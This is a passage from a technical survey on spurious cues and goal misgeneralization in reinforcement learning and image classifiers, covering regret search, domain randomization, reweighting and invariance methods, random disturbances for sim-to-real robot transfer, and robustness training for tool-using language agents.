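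Designers therefore don't need to identify the spurious cue before running a regret search, but the space of levels must include some where the cue fails. In this experiment, the designers made such levels possible by allowing an edit that moved the cheese. If they had allowed edits only to the walls and the starting position, the search could not have separated the cheese from the corner. The guarantee for minimax regret has the same limit, because it covers only distributions over levels that the adversary can choose. Domain randomization would also have worked if the designers had thought to place the cheese at random. Searching has the greatest advantage when the simulator can already produce levels where the cue fails but rarely does, and nobody knows which levels those are.

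Automatic domain randomization might also help if the coin's position were on its list of features to vary. Once a boundary test moved the coin far enough for the agent to run past it, the agent would lose reward, and training could then teach it to seek the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied whether such methods prevent goal misgeneralization.

The reward must also be correct in the levels that the search finds. In a maze, a program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese, wherever the cheese is. For a task such as tidying a room, designers might train a network to judge success. If every example of success showed the objects on one particular shelf, the network might reward the agent for putting objects there. An agent that had learned the same proxy goal would then appear to have no regret, so a search for high regret would not favor levels where the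 shelf was the wrong place.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. They suggest treating the true goal as uncertain in those cases and looking for ways to encourage safe behaviour despite this. If designers can't produce any distinguishing levels before deployment, the agent could instead detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do.

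*CoinRun* reports that an agent called ACE first trained with the coin always on the right, then continued learning in levels where the coin was elsewhere. ACE received no information about reward in those later levels, but it still learned to seek the coin. However, the method requires access to levels in which the coin has moved.

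## Why features left off the list keep their correlations

When designers randomize one feature, the others keep whatever correlation they had with the right answer. The policy may then learn to rely more on those features, and it can perform worse in deployment than if the designers had randomized nothing.

### A sign, a lamp and a tinted floor

In the earlier example, an agent chooses between two doors, with a sign that is right in 90% of training episodes and a lamp that is right in 95%. In this version, the floor in front of one door also has a faint orange tint that nobody has noticed, and that door is the correct one in 93% of training episodes. The errors of the three cues are independent.

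The best policy now takes a majority vote, because no single cue is reliable enough to overrule the other two when they agree. The vote is right in four cases:

- All three cues are right: 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.93 = 79.5%
- Only the tint is wrong: 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.07 = 6.0%
- Only the lamp is wrong: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.93 = 4.2%
- Only the sign is wrong: 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.93 = 8.8%

The total is 98.5%. In deployment, the sign is still right 90% of the time, but the lamp and the tint each mark a random door. Half the time they mark the same door, which wins the vote and is correct in half of these cases. Otherwise they cancel out and the policy follows the sign. The policy therefore scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70%.

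Now suppose the designers notice the problem with the lamp and place it by coin toss in training. Only the sign and the tint remain useful. The tint is right and the sign is wrong in 9.3% of episodes (0.93 × 0.10), and the reverse is true in 6.3% (0.90 × 0.07), so the best policy always follows the tint.

| Randomized in training | Best policy | Training score | Deployment score |
|---|---|---|---|
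| Nothing | Majority vote | 98.5% | 70% |
| Lamp | Follow the tint | 93% | 50% |
| Tint | Follow the lamp | 95% | 50% |
| Lamp and tint | Follow the sign | 90% | 90% |

The designers were right about the lamp, but randomizing it alone lowered the deployment score from 70% to 50%. They can't see this from the training score, because a policy that follows the tint scores 93%, compared with 90% for the policy they want. It would also score 93% on fresh rooms from the same simulator. The only warning is that 93% is too high for an agent that uses just the sign, and designers rarely know such a limit. Searching for levels with high regret wouldn't expose the problem either, because each cue is wrong in some rooms, so every policy fails in some rooms.

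### Mitigating one cue at a time

Image classifiers can behave in a similar way. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset in which each image shows a car, a background and a second object. The classifier has to label the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, 95% of the cars have a matching background, such as an alley or a forest road, and 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The two cues are independent for a given type of car, so both are mismatched in only 0.25% of images, or about 20 of the 8,000 training images reported in the paper's appendix.

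Li and colleagues tested four methods that use labels for the cues during training. With labels for both cues, all four methods reduced the classifier's reliance on both. With labels for only one, they reduced reliance on that cue and increased reliance on the other. The table gives results for two of the methods. Group DRO concentrates training on the groups of images with the highest error, while subsampling discards images until the groups are the same size. Each number is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from images with the training mix of cues to images where the named cue is misleading.

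| Cue labelled | Method | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | Group DRO | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Background | Subsampling | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Object | Group DRO | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Object | Subsampling | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |

In the worst case, the loss from a misleading background grew 3.9-fold. Subsampling keeps only about 800 of the 8,000 images, so the smaller training set may explain part of the increase. Group DRO, which keeps all the images, still roughly doubled the loss from the unlabelled cue.

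However, the last column improved in every row. Partial mitigation reduced errors on some images and increased them on others, so whether it helped overall depends on which images occur in deployment. If all four combinations of cues were equally common, accuracy calculated from the published figures would average about 74% for ordinary training and from about 64% to 82% for the eight pairings of a method with a single labelled cue. Randomizing one cue out of two is therefore not always as harmful as in the door example.

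Altering the images, which is closer to domain randomization, produced weaker evidence. One such method removed the accuracy loss from misleading objects in UrbanCars but barely changed the loss from misleading backgrounds, which went from 15.3 to 16.0 points. Li and colleagues also tested image alterations on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Many of the carton photographs in its training set carry a Chinese watermark, which the team discovered after researchers had used the collection for more than a decade. Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut a common network's overall accuracy by 26.7 points but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40. The rise on cartons was 30 points in a version of the network with a retrained final layer, and 36 points when training randomized either textures or backgrounds. However, the test set contains only 50 cartons, so the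 difference between 30 and 36 points is three images.

Some methods try to infer the cue automatically, for instance from what a network learns early in training. On UrbanCars, the network first relied mainly on the background and then increasingly on the object. A method that inferred the cue after one pass through the data reduced the background loss from 15.3 to 4.2 points but raised the object loss from 11.2 to 24.7. When it inferred the cue after two passes, it identified the object instead, and the background loss rose to 21.5.

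Li and colleagues' method trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and learns how to combine them. It reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but someone has to specify which kinds of cue to alter. Later related methods still have this requirement. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) accepts the concern about multiple cues and argues that the problem arises mainly when people fail to identify one of them. *MiMu* (2025), which targets several cues at once, leaves unknown cues and interactions between cues as open problems.

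### Why a remaining cue can start to decide

A theoretical reply by Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how one group of images can get worse while the worst group improves. Suppose a cue is right with probability p in training. Its weight is

weight = log( p / (1 − p) )

This makes the weights about 2.20 for the sign, 2.94 for the lamp and 2.59 for the tint. If the cues' errors are independent, the best policy adds up the weights of the cues that point to each door and picks the door with the larger total. A randomized cue has a weight of zero.

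In a room where the sign and the lamp are right but the tint is wrong, the correct door leads by 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.59 = 2.55, so the policy chooses it. Randomizing the lamp in training removes its contribution, so the lead becomes 2.20 − 2.59 = −0.39 and the policy chooses the wrong door. The lamp was a spurious cue, but in this room it helped offset the tint, which was also spurious. In general, randomizing a cue that happens to be right turns a success into a failure exactly when the lead was positive but no larger than that cue's weight.

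In the worst room, where the lamp and the tint are both misleading, the lead improves from −3.33 to −0.39. Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst combination of cues never falls as designers randomize more of them. That accuracy may not rise, though, and here it stays at zero until they randomize the tint too. The theorem does not cover the average over all rooms, which fell from 70% to 50%.

By the same rule, an incomplete list is good enough when the intended cue has more weight than all the remaining spurious cues combined. If the tint were right only 85% of the time, its weight would be 1.73, and randomizing the lamp alone would make the policy follow the sign. But two weaker unlisted cues, each right 80% of the time, would have a combined weight of 2.77, and the policy would go against the sign whenever both disagreed with it.

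These results assume a linear model, independent errors and randomization of every training example. Alavi tested them on neural networks, using pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial cues, including a colour tint, each of which indicated the correct answer 95% of the time. On images where one cue was misleading, randomizing another that had pointed to the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 points. In a version with eight cues, randomizing four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading, so the network had not learned to ignore artificial cues in general.

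The harm was much smaller when the network could easily recognize the real object. On photographs of birds with a watermark as a second cue, randomizing the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised accuracy on the worst combination from 66.5% to 93.4%, a trade that a designer would probably accept.

Having several cues also makes each one harder to detect. With the majority vote, moving the lamp to the other door changes the agent's choice only when the sign and the tint disagree, which happens in 15.6% of training rooms. In Alavi's version with eight cues, a test that changed one cue at a time and looked for changed predictions found no cues in three of five runs. A test that measured changes in the network's confidence found all eight. Both tests need a list of candidate cues to change.

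### Features that change along with a listed one

Some unlisted features need no attention because the simulator computes them from listed ones. If the tint were the lamp's glow, choosing the lamp's position by coin toss would also randomize the tint, and the best policy would follow the sign. In the example, the tint's errors are independent of the lamp's, so the tint must come from something else, such as a habit of the person who designed the rooms.

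Randomizing one feature also removes a second feature's correlation with the right answer if that correlation depends entirely on the first. If shadows predict the correct door only because of the light's direction, designers can randomize that direction and don't need to list shadows separately. But if the correct door is also always ajar and casts a wider shadow as a result, moving the light changes the shadow's shape in every room, and a wider shadow still indicates the correct door.

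Randomizing an effect does not randomize its cause. Repainting the floor at random removes the tint as a cue but leaves the lamp where it was. If one room template determines both the lamp's position and the tint, choosing the template independently of the correct door removes both cues, whereas moving only the lamp leaves the tint. Randomizing a cause also removes its effects as cues only if the simulator recomputes them after each draw. Some graphics software saves time by storing shadows in the floor's texture, and these would stay in place when the light moved.

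Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, study common causes of this kind in reinforcement learning. In their example, a self-driving car meets heavy traffic in daylight and light traffic at night. The daily rhythm of human activity connects brightness and traffic, although brightness doesn't cause traffic. Their method prepares the agent for changes in the distribution of such hidden causes. A change in human activity can bring heavy traffic to a dark street, while small random changes to the agent's observations would mostly produce slight variations on familiar scenes.

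They prove that for some tasks, a policy designed for arbitrary changes in how the world responds to actions, however large those changes are, falls short of a policy designed for changes in the hidden cause by at least an eighth of the maximum possible return. The proof doesn't show that such tasks are typical. Their method also did better than the alternatives on eight simulated driving and manipulation tasks. To apply the idea in a simulator, designers would still have to know which causes to vary, though varying one cause may also vary many effects that they never listed.

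### Methods that need the cue specified

Photographs don't come with a simulator in which someone can move the cow. Puli and colleagues therefore developed a method called NuRD, which imitates randomization by giving some training examples more weight. Each example receives the weight

p(y) / p(y | z)

where y is the label, z is the nuisance variable and the probabilities come from the training data. If half the animals are cows and 90% of the animals on grass are cows, a cow on grass counts 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times. If 10% of the animals on snow are cows, a cow on snow counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times. In the reweighted data, the background no longer predicts the animal.

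Reweighting is not always enough, because a feature of the image can mix information about the label with information about the nuisance. NuRD therefore also looks for a representation of the image such that adding the nuisance to it doesn't improve predictions of the label. Among such representations, it seeks the one most informative about the label. Puli and colleagues prove that an ideal version performs at least as well as any other representation of this kind, however the connection between nuisance and label changes, and never worse than ignoring the image.

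The proof assumes that only this connection changes between training and deployment, and that every combination of label and nuisance can occur. If the data had no cows on snow, there would be no such examples to reweight. The guarantee covers only the nuisance specified as z, so a second cue outside z could behave like the tint.

The specification can be coarse, however. For chest X-rays, Puli and colleagues used the border of the image as the nuisance, because it lies outside the lungs but carries traces of the scanner and the hospital. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one hospital dataset and 90% of the healthy images from another, and the test set reversed these proportions. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and one trained with NuRD scored 61%. The researchers had to know that the border showed nothing relevant to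 pneumonia, but they didn't have to identify the traces. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) describes another method of this type, which needs labels for the cue during training.

### Why pooled data cannot identify the spurious cue

It would be more convenient if an algorithm could find the spurious cues in the training data by itself. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show with a small example why this is impossible without further information. Two features each take the value 0 or 1, as does the label. In the pooled data, the first feature matches the label 75% of the time and the second 85% of the time, with independent errors. At least two different worlds could have produced these data:

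- The first feature determines the label with a stable reliability of 75%. The second matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another.
- The second feature determines the label with a stable reliability of 85%. The first matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in another.

If the two environments are equally common, both worlds produce the same pooled data. An algorithm that receives only these data must return the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about at least one. Lin and colleagues prove that data pooled from several environments always allow such an alternative explanation.

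An algorithm can still succeed if its built-in biases happen to suit the task. On images of coloured digits, one method that infers the environments itself scored 67.2% when shape was the stable feature, but only 17.8% when colour was. A method given the true environments scored 66.4% in the first case and 84.7% in the second.

Lin and colleagues' own method, also called ZIN, uses additional information about each example, such as when or where someone recorded it. The method tries out ways of dividing the data into environments on the basis of this information, and penalizes features whose connection with the label differs between them. Write H(Y | X) for the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once X is known, Z for the additional information and ρ(Z) for a division based on it. The method requires two conditions:

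1. For the stable features Xᵥ, every division satisfies H(Y | Xᵥ, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | Xᵥ). Knowing the environment adds nothing once the stable features are known.
2. For each spurious feature Xₛ, some division satisfies H(Y | Xₛ) − H(Y | Xₛ, ρ(Z)) ≥ C, where C is greater than zero. The feature's connection with the label must visibly change somewhere.

If the first condition fails, the method drops a stable feature, and if the second fails, it keeps a spurious one. For the rooms with two doors, Z might record which software version generated each room. This would help with the tint only if the tint's reliability differed between versions.

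In an experiment on recognizing smiling in photographs of faces, accuracy depended on the choice of Z. Smiling was correlated with gender in the training data. With one recorded attribute as Z, accuracy in the worst test was 47.6%, the same as with ordinary training. With seven attributes, including age and hair colour, it was 67.3%, even though gender was not among them.

The main proof assumes that the data already come as separate features and that the method only chooses which to keep. It also assumes that every feature adds some information about the label, and that the penalty for a spurious feature doesn't disappear when other features are selected with it. Lin and colleagues extend the result to linear combinations of features but have no guarantee for general neural networks, which must construct their own features from pixels.

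### How many differences between environments are enough

Suppose an algorithm does know which environment each example comes from. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ask how different the environments must be. In their model, the spurious features in environment e are

Xₛ = μₑ · Y + noise

where the vector μₑ says how strongly each feature follows the label. They combine the differences between all pairs of environments into one matrix:

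F = Σ (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ

If k of the d directions are stable, the algorithm can identify them when F has rank d − k. This rank condition means that every spurious direction, including every combination of spurious features, differs between at least two environments. The result holds except in special cases where effects cancel exactly. The rank condition requires at least d − k + 1 environments.

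As a rough illustration, let the two entries of μ describe the lamp and the tint. The original rooms have μ = (1, 1), and rooms with a random lamp have μ = (0, 1). The difference is (1, 0), so the rank is 1, but two spurious directions require a rank of 2. Adding a hundred environments that differ only in the lamp's reliability would leave the rank at 1, while adding rooms with a random tint would raise it to 2. The tint's connection with the answer must vary across environments, because a cue with the same connection in every environment can't be distinguished from a stable feature.

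The size of the differences matters as well. Under further assumptions, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| · γ²)

where |E| is the number of environments and γ measures how much they differ. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of examples required. In the team's synthetic tests, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly identified features from 20% to 100%. Their tests on photographs are harder to interpret, because the "high diversity" setting also had a weaker spurious correlation, and ordinary training improved there too.

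The rank condition is sufficient but not always necessary, since fewer differences may be enough to identify the stable features when the environments have more structure. The proof also covers only linear relationships with Gaussian noise. Even when the data contain enough information, finding the stable features may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct cases that an exhaustive search can solve but no efficient algorithm can, if a related problem is as hard as they assume. They do not show that ordinary vision or robotics tasks are among these cases.

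Domain randomization usually gives the algorithm less information than these theorems assume. It pools all the levels and maximizes average return, without checking whether a cue is equally reliable in each group of levels. A few rooms with a random tint would satisfy the rank condition, but a policy trained on the pooled rooms would still follow the tint if it were reliable enough on average.

### An irrelevant tag and needless searches

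The tint gave the agent information that the sign did not. But in the tool-use experiment by Yang and colleagues, the tag was redundant, since the wording of a question already showed whether it was about facts or mathematics. The tag still raised needless web searches on school mathematics problems by 39.2 percentage points.

The effect depended on how closely the cue matched the type of question. In runs with another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, Yang and colleagues varied the share of its appearances that were on factual questions. On harder mathematics problems, the cue raised searching by 21.7 points when the share was 100%, by 12.1 at 90% and by 11.7 at 80%, but it had no effect at 70%. At 50%, where the cue carried no information, the increase was 2.1 points, close to the 1.5 for agents that had never seen it in training. Randomizing the cue would therefore have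 worked, but partly breaking the correlation was enough. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the apparent threshold between 70% and 80% is uncertain.

Yang and colleagues think that competence helps such habits form, which would explain why tags on the mathematics problems had little effect. During training, the agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. This explanation would also fit the finding in Song, Li and colleagues' survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) that larger language models are often more prone to picking up spurious cues from examples in a prompt. But the tool-use experiment can't establish that improving an agent generally makes it more vulnerable, because it uses one model with 7 billion parameters and compares only two tasks, which also differ in other ways.

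The researchers then changed the reward. The agent earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.5 points for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. Searching on tagged school problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy rose by almost 10 percentage points to 92.8%.

The researchers could use this reward without identifying the tag, but they had to know which behaviour might go wrong and have a judge that could recognize it. A judge with the same mistaken association might have approved the needless searches. The published results with this reward cover only mathematics problems, so they don't show whether the agents still searched when a factual question required it.

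## Random disturbances meant to cover unmodelled effects

Automatic domain randomization (ADR) can't vary an effect that the simulator doesn't model, such as a cable that drags on one finger, so Akkaya and colleagues also disturbed the simulated hand and cube at random. A policy that copes with many arbitrary disturbances may also cope with a real effect that moves the hand in a similar way.

### The random network adversary

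At the start of each training episode, the simulator creates a small neural network with random weights, which stay fixed until the episode ends. The network receives the measured positions of the fingertips and the cube, along with the cube's orientation and face angles. It outputs an action for every joint, and the hand carries out a mixture of this action and the policy's own:

executed action = (1 − α) × policy's action + α × random network's action

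If α is 0.1 and the policy outputs +1 for a joint while the random network outputs −1, the joint receives 0.8. The simulator also applies forces and torques to each piece of the cube, scaled to the piece's mass and inertia. A second number, β, sets their strength.

ADR adjusts α and β just as it adjusts friction and cube size, so the disturbances can grow stronger as the policy improves. Both values can also differ between joints or between pieces of the cube, which makes some parts of the simulation harder to control than others.

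Akkaya and colleagues call this method the random network adversary, although they don't train the network to make the hand fail. They also tried adversaries trained for that purpose and simple random perturbations, but random networks gave the best transfer from one simulation to another. They think this is because diversity helps transfer. Random networks produce more varied disturbances than a trained adversary, although the trained adversary is a stronger opponent. The researchers give no figures for the transfer comparison, and it doesn't show how much the method helped on the real hand.

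Keeping the weights fixed during an episode probably matters. If the simulator drew a new disturbance at every step, the pushes would partly cancel out, and the policy couldn't use one push to predict the next. A fixed network pushes in a similar way whenever the hand and cube return to a similar position, much as a sticky joint would, and a policy with memory can learn to compensate for these pushes during the episode. However, the random network has no memory and receives no speeds, so it can't imitate effects that depend on how the hand reached its position, such as slack in the gears.

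### Random forces on a robot arm

Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, tested whether random disturbances could replace randomized parameters altogether. Their simplest method, random force injection, leaves every physical setting fixed and adds a random term f to the simulator's equation of motion:

M(q) · dv/dt + c(q, v) = τ + external forces + f

Here q and v are the positions and velocities of the robot and any objects, M describes how their mass resists acceleration, c collects forces such as gravity, and τ is the torque from the motors. The simulator draws a new f at each time step from a range centred on zero.

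The researchers tested three tasks on a real robot arm: reaching a point above a table, pushing a puck to a target, and tilting a plate so that a puck slid to a target. The results table covers policies without memory, based on 21 attempts each for reaching and pushing and 7 for sliding.

| Varied in training | Reaching succeeded | Pushing succeeded | Sliding succeeded | Puck fell off the plate |
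|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| Simulator parameters | 62% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% | 57% |
| Random forces, observation noise and delays | 71% | 38% | 0% | 14% |

Random forces did best on all three tasks, although the 14% for sliding comes from a single success. They were also much easier to set up. To randomize the simulator's parameters, the team had to choose ranges for 31 to 67 of them, depending on the task, and it took several days. For random forces, the team chose 7 to 13 ranges in a few hours.

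Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did no worse than the alternatives, because a more detailed breakdown of returns showed no clear winner. They also limited how much they tuned each method after seeing real-world results. On the pushing task, the policy trained with randomized parameters succeeded 55% of the time in its own randomized simulator, while the policy trained with random forces succeeded every time in its own. Part of the difference on the real arm may therefore come from how well each policy learned the task rather than how well it transferred.

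Policies with memory generally did worse. With random forces, for example, adding memory lowered success at reaching from 86% to 10%. The researchers suggest that episodes of 6 to 8 seconds were too short for a policy to work out the physics, or that these policies needed more tuning. The random forces also changed at every step, so a policy had nothing lasting to identify.

Later work extended the method to legged robots, adding random biases to the noise. Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization* that random forces can emulate randomized dynamics.

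### Random networks on a walking robot

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* explains why a random network might cover effects that a list of parameters misses. Making a robot's leg heavier has the same effect on its movement as keeping the original leg and adding suitable torques at the joints. Randomizing any physical parameter therefore amounts to adding a torque that depends on the robot's state. But the simulator's equations limit which torques its parameters can produce. If the simulator treats joints as rigid, for instance, no choice of mass or damping will make them behave like springs.

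The researchers replaced most of the usual randomized parameters with a small random network, redrawn for each episode, that applied up to 50 newton-metres of extra torque at each leg joint. They compared this method with ordinary domain randomization and the extended form of random force injection, using TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 1.8 metres tall and weighs about 100 kilograms.

In one simulated test, the researchers added springs to the robot's joints, which no method had included in training, and commanded it to walk at 0.8 metres per second. It averaged 0.36 metres per second when trained with random networks, 0.06 with random forces and 0.00 with ordinary randomization. Another test combined soft ground, uneven terrain and altered feet. All three policies trained with ordinary randomization fell within six seconds, and two of the three trained with random forces fell within a minute,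 but none of the three trained with random networks fell.

On the real robot, all the methods did about equally well on the laboratory floor. On a gym mat 6 centimetres thick, every policy trained with ordinary randomization fell. Some of the policies trained with random forces completed the walk, as did all of those trained with random networks.

The ordinary randomization may have been a weak baseline, because its policies averaged only 0.42 metres per second in the first test even without springs. Still, the springs illustrate what this kind of disturbance can cover. A spring's torque depends on the joint's position, which was also an input to the random networks, so some of them would have acted a little like springs. But the simulated springs had a stiffness of 250 newton-metres per radian, so when a joint bent by more than 0.2 radians, its spring exerted more torque than any random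 network could produce. This may be one reason why the robot walked at less than half the commanded speed.

### A quadruped that didn't need randomization

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, asked whether making a robot robust to some physical changes also makes it robust to others. They worked with Laikago, a four-legged robot that other researchers had failed to control with policies transferred directly from simulation. Xie and colleagues succeeded without randomizing the physics. Their trotting robot carried an extra 10 kilograms and tolerated a delay of 16 milliseconds.

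They attribute the difference to two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and their motor controllers were soft, meaning they corrected errors in joint angles gently. Policies that lacked the velocity estimate or used stiff controllers failed on the real robot.

The researchers then tried to fix these two designs by randomizing delay, mass, inertia and controller stiffness during training. They deliberately left out sideways pushes and slopes. The table gives the largest disturbance the simulated robot could withstand without and with randomization.

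| Disturbance | Randomized in training | Pacing without velocity estimate | Trotting with stiff controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra load | Yes, as body mass | 18 → 9 kg | 18 → 8 kg |
| Delay | Yes | 12 → 38 ms | 17 → 41 ms |
| Sideways push | No | 22 → 13 N | 18 → 12 N |
| Uphill slope | No | 4° → 4° | 10° → 12° |
| Downhill slope | No | 7° → 9° | 5° → 1° |

Randomization greatly increased tolerance to delay, but the real robot's delay was already under 4 milliseconds. It brought little or no benefit on slopes, and robots trained with it withstood smaller pushes on average. Each figure averages only three trained policies, whose results sometimes varied widely, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Neither design worked on the real robot, even with randomization.

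In a further experiment, Xie and colleagues applied sideways pushes while training the policies that lacked a velocity estimate, but these policies still fell sideways on the real robot. A robot needs to detect that it is drifting before it can correct the drift, and the pushes didn't give the policies a velocity estimate.

Xie and colleagues recommend finding out which errors matter and randomizing only those. Randomizing delay alone raised the delay their policies could tolerate from 17 to 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the real robot. They also recommend checking the policy's inputs and the motor controllers before adding randomization. Their policies had no memory, and they accept that a policy needs varied training to learn to adapt. They expect that other robots, or faster movements such as jumping, may need more randomization.

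Later experience with legged robots is mixed. *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022) reports that a real robot moved shakily when its controller was trained without randomized dynamics. The researchers attribute the shaking to small errors in features such as leg length and centre of mass. *One Policy to Run Them All* (2024), which trains one policy for many legged robots, cites earlier work to argue that extensive randomization is necessary, and varies as many features as possible.

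Xie later co-wrote *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Morisawa and colleagues, 2025), which uses randomization to make up for an unmodelled effect. The team trained a humanoid robot in a simulator with only a simple model of joint friction, although real joint friction is more complicated. They drew new values for friction, damping and mass about every half second during an episode, which they found much more effective than drawing them once at the start. This kept the policy from relying on one simple friction law. They also varied the softness and unevenness of the ground, and the real robot crossed the indoor test terrain in six of nine trials.

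### Overcautious policies

Disturbances in training can make bold movements too risky to be worth learning. When Xie and colleagues added randomization to their successful trotting design, its top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. In the sliding task of Valassakis and colleagues, the policy trained with randomized parameters never got the puck to the target, though it didn't let it fall. The policy trained with random forces let the puck fall in four of seven attempts and succeeded once.

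Strong disturbances can prevent an agent from learning a skill. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) reports that random pushes in training kept a two-legged robot from learning to jump or to stand still after walking. One precaution is to leave some of the training undisturbed. The TOCABI team applied its random networks in only half of the simulated worlds because the robot otherwise didn't learn a proper gait.

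Some methods deliberately make the policy cautious by training it on the worlds where it does worst, or against an adversary that learns to destabilize it. In their survey, He and Xu judge that this helps when designers don't know the target conditions and failure would be serious, but otherwise reduces performance unnecessarily. A robot that carries glass might reasonably move slowly, but the same caution would prevent a robot that has to jump from doing its task.

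### Runtime errors that a language agent never saw in training

Language models that call software tools face disturbances of a different kind. A user misspells a word, two tools have the same name, or a server fails to reply. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested whether training on some of these disturbances helps with others. They took 199 tasks from existing benchmarks and altered them in 22 ways, which fall into four groups:

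- misspelled or reworded requests and reworded tool descriptions
- extra tools with the same name as the right one, or a similar function
- misleading names and descriptions that make a worse tool look cheaper or faster
- runtime errors, in which the agent's first tool call returns a message such as a timeout and the agent has to try again

The first three groups only require edits to the text of a task, while runtime errors occur after the agent has acted. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 altered tasks from the first three groups and left out runtime errors. They compared it with a public model that other researchers had trained from the same starting point, with the same code and settings, on unaltered tasks. They also trained a version on an equal mixture of altered and unaltered tasks.

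| Training | Accuracy on unaltered tasks | Accuracy with runtime errors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no tool training | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 |
| Unaltered tasks | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 |
| Half altered tasks | 65.8% | 42.6% | 23.2 |
| All altered tasks | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 |

Training on altered tasks reduced the gap from 31.5 to 23.1 points, or by about 27%. Each gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, but both models were tested on the same tasks, and a paired test indicates that the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). These statistics account for the choice of test tasks but not for variation between training runs. The half-altered mixture gave a similar result, which is some reassurance that the reduction does not depend on one run.

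The result looks less surprising given the first row of the table, where the starting model has a gap of only 23.7 points. Ordinary tool training had therefore made the agent more fragile, and training on altered tasks seems mostly to have avoided this. The agent trained on altered tasks was also about 4 points more accurate with runtime errors than the starting model.

Zhou and colleagues think the agent had become more persistent. Among about 1,200 tests with runtime errors, the model trained on unaltered tasks gave up without a second call 380 times, compared with about 240 times for the model trained on altered tasks. The model trained on altered tasks also made about 34 more wrong calls, so roughly three quarters of the reduction in giving up turned into correct answers.

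This explains how training could help with errors that don't resemble misspellings or duplicate tools. The correct response to every runtime error in the benchmark was to try the right tool again. The errors always followed the first call and always went away. The benchmark doesn't test whether the agent knows when to stop retrying, which matters in real use because some errors are permanent and repeating a payment or an order after a timeout could do harm.

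Another experiment compared indirect training with training on the disturbance itself. The model trained on unaltered tasks chose correctly in 18.8% of the tasks with misleading names and descriptions. Training on only the first two groups of alterations raised this to 23.0%, while a training set of the same size that also included misleading names and descriptions raised it to 30.3%. Training on unrelated disturbances therefore provided a little over a third of the improvement that came from including the tested one.

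In many of the remaining errors, the models preferred tools whose names suggested efficiency, even when the description gave a higher cost. Randomly misspelling a user's request does not reduce this preference.

### Disturbed images and the cues that survive

Designers can disturb images without listing the objects in them or how each might vary. OpenAI, for example, added random noise and colour shifts to its vision model's training images. A stronger method, random convolution, replaces every pixel with a randomly weighted sum of that pixel and its neighbours, using the same weights across the whole image. New weights change the colours and fine textures of everything in view but preserve most outlines and positions.

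How much such disturbances help depends on what they change. Tobin and colleagues, for example, gained much more from random textures than from image noise.

Even a random filter can leave a spurious cue in place. In the earlier example with two doors, a faint orange tint on the floor usually marks the correct one. After filtering, the tinted patch might be blue and the rest of the floor green, so an agent that looks for orange would no longer find the door. But the patch would still usually differ from the surrounding floor, and an agent could learn to choose the door with the odd patch, which would make the cue as useful as before.

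Noise can make such a cue harder to read. Suppose the designers have already randomized the lamp, which leaves the sign, right in 90% of training episodes, and the tint, right in 93%. If noise makes the agent misread each of them in 5% of episodes, their reliability becomes

sign: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86.0%

tint: 0.93 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.05 = 88.7%

The best policy still follows the tint. Noise that affects both cues equally can't make the sign the better cue unless the agent misreads them at least half the time. If the noise affected only the tint, the sign would become the better cue once the agent misread the tint in more than 3.5% of episodes. Image noise might happen to have this effect, because a faint colour is easy to obscure, but it would equally obscure a faint feature that the agent needs, such as a hairline crack for an inspection robot.

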